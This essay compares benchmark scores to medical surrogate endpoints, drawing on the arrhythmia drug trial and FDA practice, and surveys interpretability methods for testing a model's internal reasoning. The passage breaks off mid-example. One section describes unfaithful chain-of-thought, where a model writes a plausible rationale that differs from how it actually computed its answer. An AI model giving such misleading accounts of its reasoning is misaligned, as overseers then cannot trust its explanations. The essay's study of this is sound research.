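# When a benchmark score is valid evidence of sound internal reasoning

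## What a benchmark score is asked to stand in for

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that developers and outside testers use to measure AI models. In the simplest case, a benchmark score is the share of those problems that a model answers correctly. Developers, journalists and buyers often read a high score as evidence that the model reasons well, which nobody has measured directly. Researchers who run drug trials often make a similar inference when they record something quick and cheap to measure, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome that patients care about, such as a stroke. The substitute is called a surrogate endpoint, and statisticians have worked out rules for when it is safe to use one. The same rules bear on whether a model's right answers are good evidence of a sound process inside it.

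A pupil can get correct answers by an invalid method. Asked to simplify 16/64, a pupil strikes out the two sixes and writes 1/4, which is correct. The trick also works on 19/95 (1/5), 26/65 (2/5) and 49/98 (4/8, or 1/2). MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation* gives these as the only four such fractions below one with a two-digit numerator and denominator. The pupil would get full marks on a test of exactly these four, but on 12/24 would strike out the twos and write 1/4 instead of 1/2.

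A little algebra shows how narrow the success is. Call the digits of the numerator $a$ and $b$, and the digits of the denominator $b$ and $c$, so that the fraction is $(10a+b)/(10b+c)$. Striking out $b$ leaves $a/c$. The two are equal only when

$$c = \frac{10ab}{9a+b}.$$

For 16/64, $a=1$ and $b=6$, which gives $c = 60/15 = 4$, as required. For 12/24, $a=1$ and $b=2$, which gives $20/11$, which is not a digit. If all digits are non-zero, 360 fractions below one have this form, and the trick gives the right value for four of them. A pupil who uses the trick therefore scores 100% on the teacher's test and about 1% on a test of all 360 fractions. A classmate who divides top and bottom by their largest common factor scores 100% on both, so the teacher's test does not distinguish between the two pupils.

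The classmate's method is an example of sound internal reasoning, which is a computation that uses the relations that make the answer right, and so gives right answers across a stated range of problems and not only on the test items. Here, the relations are that 16 divides both 16 and 64, and that dividing both by the same number leaves the fraction's value unchanged. The definition needs a stated range because a pupil can reason soundly about two-digit fractions but be unable to handle algebraic ones. It includes the relations because a third pupil might memorise all 360 answers and be right across the whole range without doing any arithmetic.

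Striking out digits is a heuristic, a rule that gives the right answer on some problems of a kind and the wrong answer on others. A shortcut is a feature of the test material that predicts the right answer but has nothing to do with why it is right. The shortcut in the teacher's four items is that the digits left after striking out always form the right fraction. The misleading score requires both the pupil's heuristic and the test's shortcut.

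The definition above assumes less than the everyday notion of reasoning, and it is preferable because we can apply it without first agreeing on what AI "reasoning" is. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop on AI measurement where participants had almost no common view of what the term means, or of whether models reason at all. A computation can satisfy the definition without resembling human thought, because the definition concerns only what the computation uses and across what range of cases it keeps working.

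### How testers compute a score

The arithmetic of a score is simple. If $s_i$ is 1 when the model gets item $i$ right and 0 when it does not, the score on $n$ items is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

To get each $s_i$, a tester puts the problem into a standard wording, runs the model, finds the final answer in its output, and compares that answer with a reference. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes using prompt templates, a text pattern that extracts the chosen letter on multiple-choice questions, and a second language model that judges whether a differently worded answer matches the reference in meaning. These details affect scores. A marker who compares the pupil's 4/8 with the reference answer 1/2 character by character will mark it wrong, and the perfect score will drop to 75%.

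The software that connects a model to a test, called the harness, can change the model's score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model into interactive puzzle environments without telling it the rules or the goal. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. Each score therefore measures the model together with its harness, so anyone using the benchmark to judge how well the model reasons has to choose which score to use.

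The scoring procedure does not examine how the model reached its answer. For most purposes this is an advantage, because final answers are easy to check and people seldom disagree about them. But any conclusion about the model's reasoning is then an inference that needs support from evidence other than the score.

### Surrogate endpoints

In a clinical trial, an endpoint is a measurement of what happens to the participants. The American drug regulator, the FDA, distinguishes clinical outcomes from surrogate endpoints. Clinical outcomes directly record whether patients feel better, function better or live longer. Investigators use surrogate endpoints instead when the clinical outcome would take very long to observe or when they already understand the link between the two. For example, strokes are rare enough that a trial must follow many people for years to count them, while a blood pressure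 cuff gives a reading in a minute. The FDA accepts systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) as a surrogate for stroke because enough trials have shown that lowering it also lowers the risk of stroke. The agency approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 based on a surrogate endpoint.

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, define a surrogate endpoint as one that replaces a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives, and that is expected to predict a treatment's effect on that outcome. The second requirement is harder to meet. For blood pressure to be a surrogate for stroke, a drug that lowers it must also prevent strokes, by an amount doctors can predict from the fall in pressure. It is not enough that people with high blood pressure have more strokes.

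Even blood pressure, the textbook case, meets this standard only in part. In *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012) pooled 18 randomised trials of blood pressure drugs and measured how well the fall in pressure in each trial accounted for the fall in strokes. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), systolic pressure scored 0.41 and diastolic pressure (the lower reading) scored 0.64. They also estimated that a drug has to lower systolic pressure by about 7 mmHg more than the comparison treatment before a doctor can count on any benefit for stroke. When they repeated the analysis for deaths from all causes, they could find no such threshold. The same reading in the same trials was thus a respectable surrogate for stroke but not a usable one for death, so a surrogate can only be judged against a specific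 outcome.

Statisticians label the three parts of the problem Z, S and T. Z is the intervention, meaning whatever someone changes and compares. S is the surrogate endpoint, and T is the true endpoint, the outcome of interest. These roles carry over to AI as follows.

| | Medicine | The pupil | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Z**, intervention | a blood pressure drug | a lesson on fractions | a training method, dataset or prompt |
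| **S**, surrogate endpoint | systolic blood pressure | marks on the four fractions | the benchmark score, or the correctness of one answer |
| **T**, true endpoint | stroke | whether the pupil uses common factors | whether the model reached its answer by a sound internal process |

The analogy between blood pressure and a benchmark score is imperfect. Doctors who wait long enough can count the strokes, but waiting does not reveal a model's internal process. Also, high blood pressure is a step towards a stroke, whereas the reasoning produces the test score.

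### Four claims that one score may support

A benchmark score is a surrogate for something specific, so it matters which conclusion a reader wants to draw from it. People commonly draw at least four different conclusions, and they don't always keep them separate.

The most modest claim a benchmark score is used to support is that the model will score about as well on new items of the same kind. Sampling theory justifies this claim if the items are a fair sample and the model did not see them in training. On a test of 448 questions with 87% right, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a new batch drawn the same way should give a similar result. The pupil who simplifies fractions by striking out matching digits would also keep passing if the teacher kept drawing from the list of fractions where this works. MathWorld gives three-digit examples such as 106/265, where striking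 out the sixes leaves 10/25, which is the correct value.

A stronger claim is that the model will do well on different kinds of problems. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel (2025) imagines people using a single score on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to judge whether a model can write a research paper or help with high-school homework. Sampling theory can't support either inference, because neither task was in the pool from which the test items were drawn. The pupil's failure on 12/24 is of this kind.

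Readers may also take a benchmark score as evidence that the model's written argument is valid. Current models usually write out steps, known as written reasoning or a chain of thought, before or with an answer. A reader may assume that the steps are valid because the answer is right, but checking this requires reading the steps.

The last claim is that the model's internal computation is sound, in the sense defined above. Checking this means looking inside the model or designing problems on which sound and unsound processes would give different answers.

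The first two claims are about what a model will do, and more testing can settle them. Someone who takes a score as evidence of reasoning is relying on the claims about the written argument and the internal computation. These two claims are separate, because the written steps can differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. The pupil could strike out the sixes and then, knowing what teachers like to see, write "divide top and bottom by 16", which is a valid argument for an answer reached by an unsound method. Conversely, the classmate could do the division properly but make a slip in writing it down.

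Researchers call a language model's written reasoning faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) treats unfaithful reasoning as a significant limitation of current methods. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that the mismatch is systematic and most common under certain conditions, such as when a prompt hints at an answer or a problem has many steps. Models get more answers right when they write out their steps, but Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore observe in *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) that such gains do not show that the internal computation depends on the text, since a model may write a fluent rationale while computing the answer in another way.

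### Scores read as reasoning

Announcements of new models regularly treat a benchmark score as a measure of reasoning. In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reported a score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar logic puzzles, and called this "more than double the reasoning performance of 3 Pro". The Decoder, which gave the earlier model's score as 31.1%, headed its report "Reasoning performance more than doubles on ARC-AGI-2". These scores show that the share of puzzles solved more than doubled. If that meant reasoning had improved by the same factor, then the reasoning of the best entrant in the ARC Prize competition would have nearly quadrupled within a year, since *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) puts the winning score on that benchmark at 91.25%, up from 24.03%.

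Google has some grounds for its inference. The puzzles are designed to be new to the model, so stored answers should be of little use, and better reasoning is a plausible explanation for a jump of 46 points. A heuristic that happens to suit this family of puzzles could also explain the jump, and the score alone can't distinguish between the two.

Labels such as "PhD-level" are weaker still. In November 2025, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* said that its model "demonstrates PhD-level reasoning with top scores" on two tests, with 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam and 91.9% on GPQA Diamond. Since the label is applied to scores so far apart, it cannot come from the scores and seems to come from the questions. Artificial Analysis lists GPQA Diamond as "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark", where "graduate-level" describes how hard the questions are for people, not how a model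 answers them. Anthropic's launch table for Claude Opus 4.5 similarly listed a GPQA score of 87% under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. Reuel objects that a multiple-choice test in three sciences does not necessarily test reasoning of any form.

Researchers, as well as AI companies, treat benchmark scores as evidence of reasoning. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) notes that when researchers claim a model reasons like a physician, they usually support the claim with a benchmark, often one built from licensing exam questions. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. This is sound advice, but it leaves open how to establish the match when the claim is about something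 inside the model.

### Who calls this a surrogate problem

The Surrogate Science project studies how to develop and validate proxies for high-stakes decisions. Its GitHub page groups drug trials with business targets and economic indices, then extends the comparison to AI. It calls the use of written reasoning as a proxy for internal computations "a surrogacy problem", and describes the use of language models in place of human judges in the same way. The page does not list benchmark scores, but the case for including them is if anything stronger, because a mark for the final answer contains less information about the computation than a page of written steps does.

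Other papers have borrowed the medical idea of a surrogate but use a different true endpoint. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) uses surrogate outcomes to examine what a benchmark can establish about using a model in real care. Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies the statistics of surrogate endpoints to software companies that want to release a change based on an offline test. There, the true endpoint T is what users do afterward, such as whether a customer's problem stays solved for a week without a human stepping in. The same mathematics applies to internal reasoning, but showing that a score predicts satisfied customers would not show that it predicts a sound process.

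In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ask when an open model, whose internals anyone can inspect, can stand in for a closed one. Their surrogate is a model rather than a score, but one result is still relevant here. They report that, across eleven models, agreement between two models' predictions substantially overstated how much the same parts of the input drove those predictions.

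Surrogate Science adds that surrogacy is "a species of causation not correlation". A developer who trains a model to score higher on a benchmark therefore needs to know whether the training improves the model's reasoning or only teaches it to use a shortcut, such as striking out digits, more often. A correlation between high scores and sound reasoning is not enough to establish this.

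## How surrogate endpoints have failed and succeeded in medicine

In the late 1980s, an American trial of heart drugs showed doctors how badly a correlation can mislead. The drugs had the desired effect on the surrogate endpoint but more than doubled the death rate.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats, which start out of turn in the heart's lower chambers. Most patients don't notice them. But *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes several American studies in which survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, even after allowing for how well the heart pumped. Doctors particularly feared sudden death from a fast, disordered rhythm that stops the lower chambers from pumping blood. An extra beat can set off such a rhythm, so it was reasonable to expect a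 drug that removed the extra beats to prevent some of the deaths. The beats were also easy to count with a portable recorder, whereas a trial that counts deaths needs thousands of patients.

Doctors already had drugs that suppressed the beats. The FDA had approved two of them, encainide and flecainide, for more serious rhythm disorders, and many doctors also prescribed them for mild ones. By April 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them. The companies had records on over 3,000 patients, but these showed no sign of the harm found later, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) in the *American Journal of Cardiology*.

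The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, set out to test whether the drugs saved lives. After a pilot study of about 500 patients, 27 hospitals and clinics began enrolling people in June 1987, aiming for 4,400, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) lists the entry rules. Patients had to have had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and at least six extra heartbeats an hour. If the attack was more than 90 days old, their hearts also had to be pumping weakly. The investigators excluded anyone whose irregular beats caused fainting or came in long, fast runs.

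Before randomising anyone, the investigators gave each patient encainide, flecainide or moricizine and checked whether the drug suppressed the extra beats. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this stage, and a drug had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients went on to the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo. This was a favourable test of the surrogate, because if suppressing extra beats saves lives, the benefit should appear among people whose extra beats the drugs are known to suppress.

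Instead, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms and non-fatal cardiac arrests together totalled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The trial's safety board reviewed the figures on 11 April, and the institute stopped both drugs that month.

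According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary of the final analysis, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Abnormal heart rhythms killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, and other heart problems killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Fainting, non-fatal heart attacks and other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had little warning. The heart-rhythm recordings also made the treatment look successful.

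Moricizine stayed in the trial longer but did no better. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it. The investigators ended the moricizine part of the trial early as well.

They could not explain the deaths. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe one proposed mechanism. Encainide and flecainide block the channels that let sodium into heart cells, which slows the electrical wave that makes the muscle contract. Muscle that the wave has just passed needs time to recover before it can respond again. The length of the recovering stretch is

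$$\lambda = v \times r,$$

where $v$ is the speed of the wave and $r$ is the recovery time. A wave can keep circling, for example around a scar, only if $\lambda$ is shorter than the loop. Otherwise it runs into muscle that has not recovered and dies out. A drug that cuts $v$ by a third also cuts $\lambda$ by a third, so the wave can circle in loops that used to be too short. On this account the drugs removed many of the beats that can start a circling wave, but made it easier for such a wave to keep going.

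The formula also suggests lengthening the recovery time $r$ as a remedy. Another group tried this with d-sotalol in similar patients and also had to stop the trial early, with 5.0% of patients dead on the drug and 3.1% on placebo. Lengthening the recovery time can cause a dangerous rhythm of its own, though Lane and Tinker caution that the trial did not establish this as the cause of the deaths. Relying on a plausible mechanism had proved no safer than relying on the correlation.

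### The causes of failure

In a 1996 article, the American biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets sorted the failures of surrogate endpoints by their causes. Fleming went through the same scheme, with cases, in a talk that the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) summarises. A simple equation helps to keep the causes apart:

$$\Delta_T = \alpha\beta + \delta.$$

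Here $\Delta_T$ is the treatment's total effect on the true endpoint, $\alpha$ is its effect on the surrogate, $\beta$ is how much a change in the surrogate changes the true endpoint, and $\delta$ is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint through all routes that bypass the surrogate. Positive values are good for the patient. If a trial records only the surrogate, it measures only $\alpha$. Anyone who then predicts $\Delta_T$ must supply $\beta$, usually from the observation that patients with better surrogate readings do better, and often assumes that $\delta$ is zero.

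Sometimes $\beta$ is zero, because the surrogate is not on the path to the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV who have a high count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are less likely to pass the virus to the child. The drug interleukin-2 can raise the count, but Fleming reported that this does not make transmission any less likely.

A surrogate endpoint may also fail when a disease harms patients through several pathways and the treatment blocks only the one that involves the surrogate. Fleming gave the example of a proposal to judge antibiotics by whether they cleared resistant bacteria from the gut, because a trial that counted bloodstream infections would need more than 1,000 patients. The same bacteria also live on the skin, so a drug could clear the gut and much of the risk of bloodstream infection would remain. Fleming was warning about a proposed endpoint, not reporting an observed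 failure.

Surrogate endpoints can also lead researchers to reject an effective treatment if it works in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers testing gamma-interferon originally planned to measure bacterial killing, partly to avoid giving half the children three placebo injections a week, but decided to count infections. The drug cut infections by 70% and had no effect on the measure of bacterial killing, so the original plan would have led them to discard a good treatment. Maloney notes that beta blockers, another family of heart drugs, improved survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra heartbeats, so using extra heartbeats as the surrogate could also have hidden their benefit.

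Finally, a treatment may do harm that the surrogate does not reflect, which makes $\delta$ negative. Fleming's examples include encainide, flecainide and torcetrapib. Torcetrapib raised "good" HDL cholesterol and, when given with a statin, also lowered "bad" LDL cholesterol. Investigators stopped its main trial early because patients taking it had more heart attacks and strokes and were more likely to die. The drug also raised blood pressure, which a cholesterol test does not measure.

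| What goes wrong | In the equation | Cases | Mistake it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is not on the path to the outcome | $\beta = 0$ | CD4 count and passing HIV to a child | expecting a benefit that never comes |
| The treatment blocks only one of several paths | $\alpha\beta$ covers only part of the risk | clearing bacteria from the gut (a warning) | expecting too large a benefit |
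| The treatment works by a path the surrogate misses | $\alpha = 0$, $\delta > 0$ | gamma-interferon; beta blockers | rejecting a good treatment |
| The treatment does harm outside the surrogate | $\delta < 0$ | encainide and flecainide; torcetrapib; high-dose Epogen | approving a harmful treatment |

Epogen, the last entry, shows why it can be hard to say how much each cause contributed. The drug treats anaemia in people with kidney failure by raising their haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. In a trial comparing a high dose with the standard one, each 10-point rise in haematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points, so the investigators could expect at least 25% fewer deaths. Instead the death rate was 30% higher, which Fleming attributed partly to blood clots.

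The size of the hidden harm depends on whether a higher haematocrit protects patients. If it does, the high dose should have multiplied the death rate by 0.75. It multiplied it by 1.30, so the harm by other routes must have been a factor of 1.30/0.75, or about 1.7. If a higher haematocrit only marks out healthier patients and protects nobody, there was no benefit to cancel out and the harm was a factor of 1.3. The trial's results fit both accounts because, as Fleming stressed, a trial measures only the net effect.

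The same doubt applies to the arrhythmia trial. The excess deaths point to direct harm from the drugs, since suppressing extra beats that were only a symptom of a damaged heart should not have changed the death rate. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. The excess deaths do not show whether extra beats help cause sudden death at all.

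Fleming insisted that a surrogate must lie on the causal path of the disease. Read literally, that requirement would rule out every benchmark score as a surrogate for reasoning, since the reasoning produces the score. The other causes of failure apply more easily to benchmarks. A training method can improve or worsen a model's reasoning in ways that don't show in its test answers.

### Surrogates that held up

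DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, set two requirements for a valid surrogate. It must correlate strongly with the outcome, and the treatment's effect on it must fully capture the treatment's net effect on the outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice formalized the second requirement in 1989. Few surrogates have met both requirements, and the evidence for those that have came from many trials.

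The return of colon cancer after surgery is a surrogate endpoint that has succeeded. When a surgeon removes a tumour that has spread to nearby lymph nodes, about half of patients relapse and die within five years, because some cancer cells remain. Chemotherapy aims to kill those cells. Across 18 pooled randomised trials, the more a treatment delayed or reduced relapse, the more it improved survival, roughly in proportion. So doctors can judge a new regimen of the same kind by relapses, without waiting for deaths. Fleming remarked that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least", and here relapse is so close to death that using it saves only a modest amount of time.

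HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, saves more time. *Surrogate outcomes* reports that the Common Drug Review, which advised Canada's public drug plans, accepted viral load in every HIV submission. There is a good causal reason to use it, since the virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying. Fleming thought that if a drug keeps the virus undetectable for a year in patients with very low CD4 counts, it will probably also prevent AIDS-related illness and death. But he considered the long-term outlook of newly infected people a much harder question.

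The pooled evidence on viral load is also more mixed than its reputation suggests, and the choice of cut-off can evidently matter as much as the choice of marker. *Using surrogate markers for disease*, a post on the clinician's blog gmodestmedblogs, describes a meta-analysis in which getting below 200 copies of the virus per millilitre was strongly associated with progression to AIDS or death at 48 weeks, while the stricter threshold of 50 was not.

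### Valid for one disease and one class of drug

Cholesterol shows why regulators and statisticians accept a surrogate only for particular treatments. Fleming described a review of 50 trials in which early cholesterol treatments lowered LDL by about 10% but left overall survival unchanged. Fewer patients died of heart disease, but more died of other causes. Statins later lowered LDL by about 30%, and in those trials the fall in LDL was accompanied by better survival. Cholesterol was still not a valid surrogate for heart drugs in general, because torcetrapib's effect on cholesterol wrongly suggested that it would save lives.

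Cancer doctors ran into the same problem with checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Trials often judge cancer drugs by how many tumours shrink, or by progression-free survival, which is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. DeMets and colleagues discuss an analysis of 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, in which a drug's effect on tumour shrinkage had a correlation of 0.57 with its effect on overall survival (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). For progression-free survival, the correlation was 0.42 (0.04 to 0.81). These intervals are so wide that the true relationships could be anywhere from weak to strong. DeMets and colleagues suspect that the short-term measures miss the drugs' longer-lasting effects, and they warn against assuming that what holds for chemotherapy holds for checkpoint inhibitors. Evidence from one drug may not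 carry over even to another in the same class, because the second drug may have side effects of its own.

Evidence against a surrogate or a drug also has a limited scope. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that cardiologists applied the arrhythmia trial's result too broadly. The trial had enrolled only heart attack survivors, but cardiologists stopped giving flecainide to people with almost any structural heart abnormality. Similarly, evidence linking an AI benchmark to sound reasoning under one training method would not automatically apply to a model trained another way.

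### How the American regulator grades surrogates

The FDA sorts surrogates into three grades. American law separates markers "known to predict clinical benefit" from those "reasonably likely" to do so, according to the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. The FDA calls the first group validated surrogates, and they can support traditional approval. The second group can support accelerated approval, which is meant for serious diseases that lack good treatments. AgencyIQ's *Surrogate endpoints* describes the third grade, candidate surrogates, which are still under evaluation.

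After a drug receives accelerated approval, the manufacturer must run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial does not confirm this. The FDA approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer this way, based on progression-free survival, and later revoked that approval after further trials failed to show that patients lived longer.

The safeguard works only if someone finishes the confirmatory trial. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* gives the example of eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In 2016 the FDA approved it against the advice of its own scientific staff because it slightly raised levels of a muscle protein. The agency then approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and at the time of the federation's memo no completed study had confirmed a benefit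 from any of them. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced a protein, beta-amyloid, in the brain. The agency's statisticians had found no association between changes in the protein and how patients fared in the main trials. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2024.

Since 2018, the FDA has published a table of the surrogates it accepts, under a 2016 law. Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, who worked at the FDA, write in *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (2022) that the table corrected a common belief that the agency relied on only a few surrogates. The table now has more than 200 entries, but it does not show how strong the evidence is for any of them.

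Joshua Wallach of Emory University and colleagues tried to fill that gap in *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments*, a 2024 review in *JAMA*. They took 37 markers from the table, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer, and searched for meta-analyses of clinical trials that compared a treatment's effect on the marker with its effect on patients. They found none for 22 of the markers (59%). For the other 15, they found 54 meta-analyses, with a median of 18.5 trials and about 90,000 patients, covering 109 pairings of a marker with an outcome. The meta-analyses reported a correlation or similar coefficient for 59 of these pairings. Only 10 of those 59 had at least one coefficient that met the reviewers' standard for strong evidence.

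FDA officials had previously said that traditional approval usually requires at least a meta-analysis linking the surrogate to the outcome, yet 17 of the 22 markers without one were on the list for traditional approval. Officials have since described a broader range of acceptable evidence, including biological mechanism and the agency's own unpublished analyses. This broader standard is reasonable for some markers. One of the 22 is the blood test doctors use to adjust treatment for an underactive thyroid, and the lack of a published meta-analysis gives little reason to doubt it. But outsiders cannot check the FDA's unpublished analyses, and Joseph Ross, the review's senior author, told Craven (2024), in *Study*, that the agency should publish a summary of the evidence for each marker.

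Even the strong results often rest on narrower evidence than the table suggests. Ross named protein in the urine as a good surrogate in primary glomerular disease, a group of kidney disorders. But according to gmodestmedblogs, the supporting meta-analysis covered only one disorder in the group, IgA nephropathy. Of 11 meta-analyses on LDL cholesterol, only one, based on statin trials, had strong coefficients.

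Drug companies also use surrogates outside the diseases for which the FDA lists them. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* examined 105 traditional approvals granted from 2013 to 2023 to drugs that the FDA had singled out as especially promising. Sixty-one were based only on surrogates. In 12 of those, the FDA's table of surrogates listed the one used only for a different use, and in another 10 the table did not list it at all.

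Regulators have not become noticeably warier since. The FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2026 to a drug combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, as The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM* (2026) reported. But RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a *JAMA* study which found that most cancer approvals over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of a surrogate. Those approvals did not carry the requirement for a confirmatory trial that is built into accelerated approval.

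## How a model's internal reasoning is measured

The investigators in the arrhythmia trial could count deaths, but researchers cannot directly count the answers that a model reached by a sound process. Anyone can run an open model, record every intermediate value, change one and run the model again, which no doctor can do with a patient. But it is hard to work out what the values mean.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to measure a model's internal reasoning. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. Language models also have attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.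 A circuit is a small part of a network that, researchers propose, carries out a given task.

Take a network that adds three digits $a$, $b$ and $c$. One sound method is to add the first two, store the sum, and then add the third. Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of neurons at location $L$ holds the stored sum. The table lists the four main ways to test this, from weakest to strongest.

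| Instrument | What the researcher does | What comes out | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe** | trains a simple classifier to read $a+b$ from the activations at $L$ | the classifier's accuracy | $L$ contains information about $a+b$ | whether the network uses it |
| **Ablation** | overwrites $L$ with zeros or average values | the change in the answer | the answer depends on $L$ | what $L$ contributes |
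| **Activation patching** | copies into $L$ the activations from another problem | the change in the answer | what differs at $L$ between the two problems affects the answer | whether that difference is $a+b$ |
| **Interchange intervention** | makes the same copy, but first works out what the proposed algorithm predicts | the share of correct predictions | $L$ plays the part of $a+b$ in the tested cases | whether another algorithm fits equally well |

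### Probes

A probe can be accurate even if the network never uses the information the probe finds, because the probe is trained and tested without using the network's answer. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a small network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. Neuroscientists have the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the category of an object someone is looking at can be read from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will classify it.

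Probes can even succeed on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing at every layer, but they did about as well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from those copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information these probes detect is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers, so a random network is a fairer baseline than guessing.

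### Ablation and patching

Ablation tests whether a model's answer depends on a component, but it can mislead about why. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to pick a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from questions about other countries also did almost nothing. These neurons have nearly the same activations on every question, so there is no sign that they carry information about a particular country. The network needs their constant signal, but by the usual standard, the ablation result alone would be enough to count them as part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

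*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found a similar lack of specificity in circuits made of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons. Across six tasks and five models, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by about as much as removing the circuit for a different task. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for the loss. For reasons like these, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats an ablation result as the effect of that particular ablation, not as proof that the function is located in one place.

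Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run instead of blanking them. Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to another character, Scar. Yavuz first asked a model only who the main character was, then copied the activations of 12 neurons into its run on the full question. The model then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". Across three models, the same procedure made the answer start with the result of the first step on 9 of 11, 9 of 11 and 8 of 10 questions, while patching random neurons never did.

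Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question into the 12 neurons also substantially weakened the model's preference for the right answer, so some of the effect comes from disrupting the computation. Yavuz does not claim that the neurons hold only the halfway result.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is a patch for which the researcher has worked out the expected answer in advance. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with the sum of three digits:

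1. State the algorithm: compute $s = a + b$, then answer $s + c$. State the location: $L$ holds $s$.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It answers 6.
3. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at $L$, which should represent 9.
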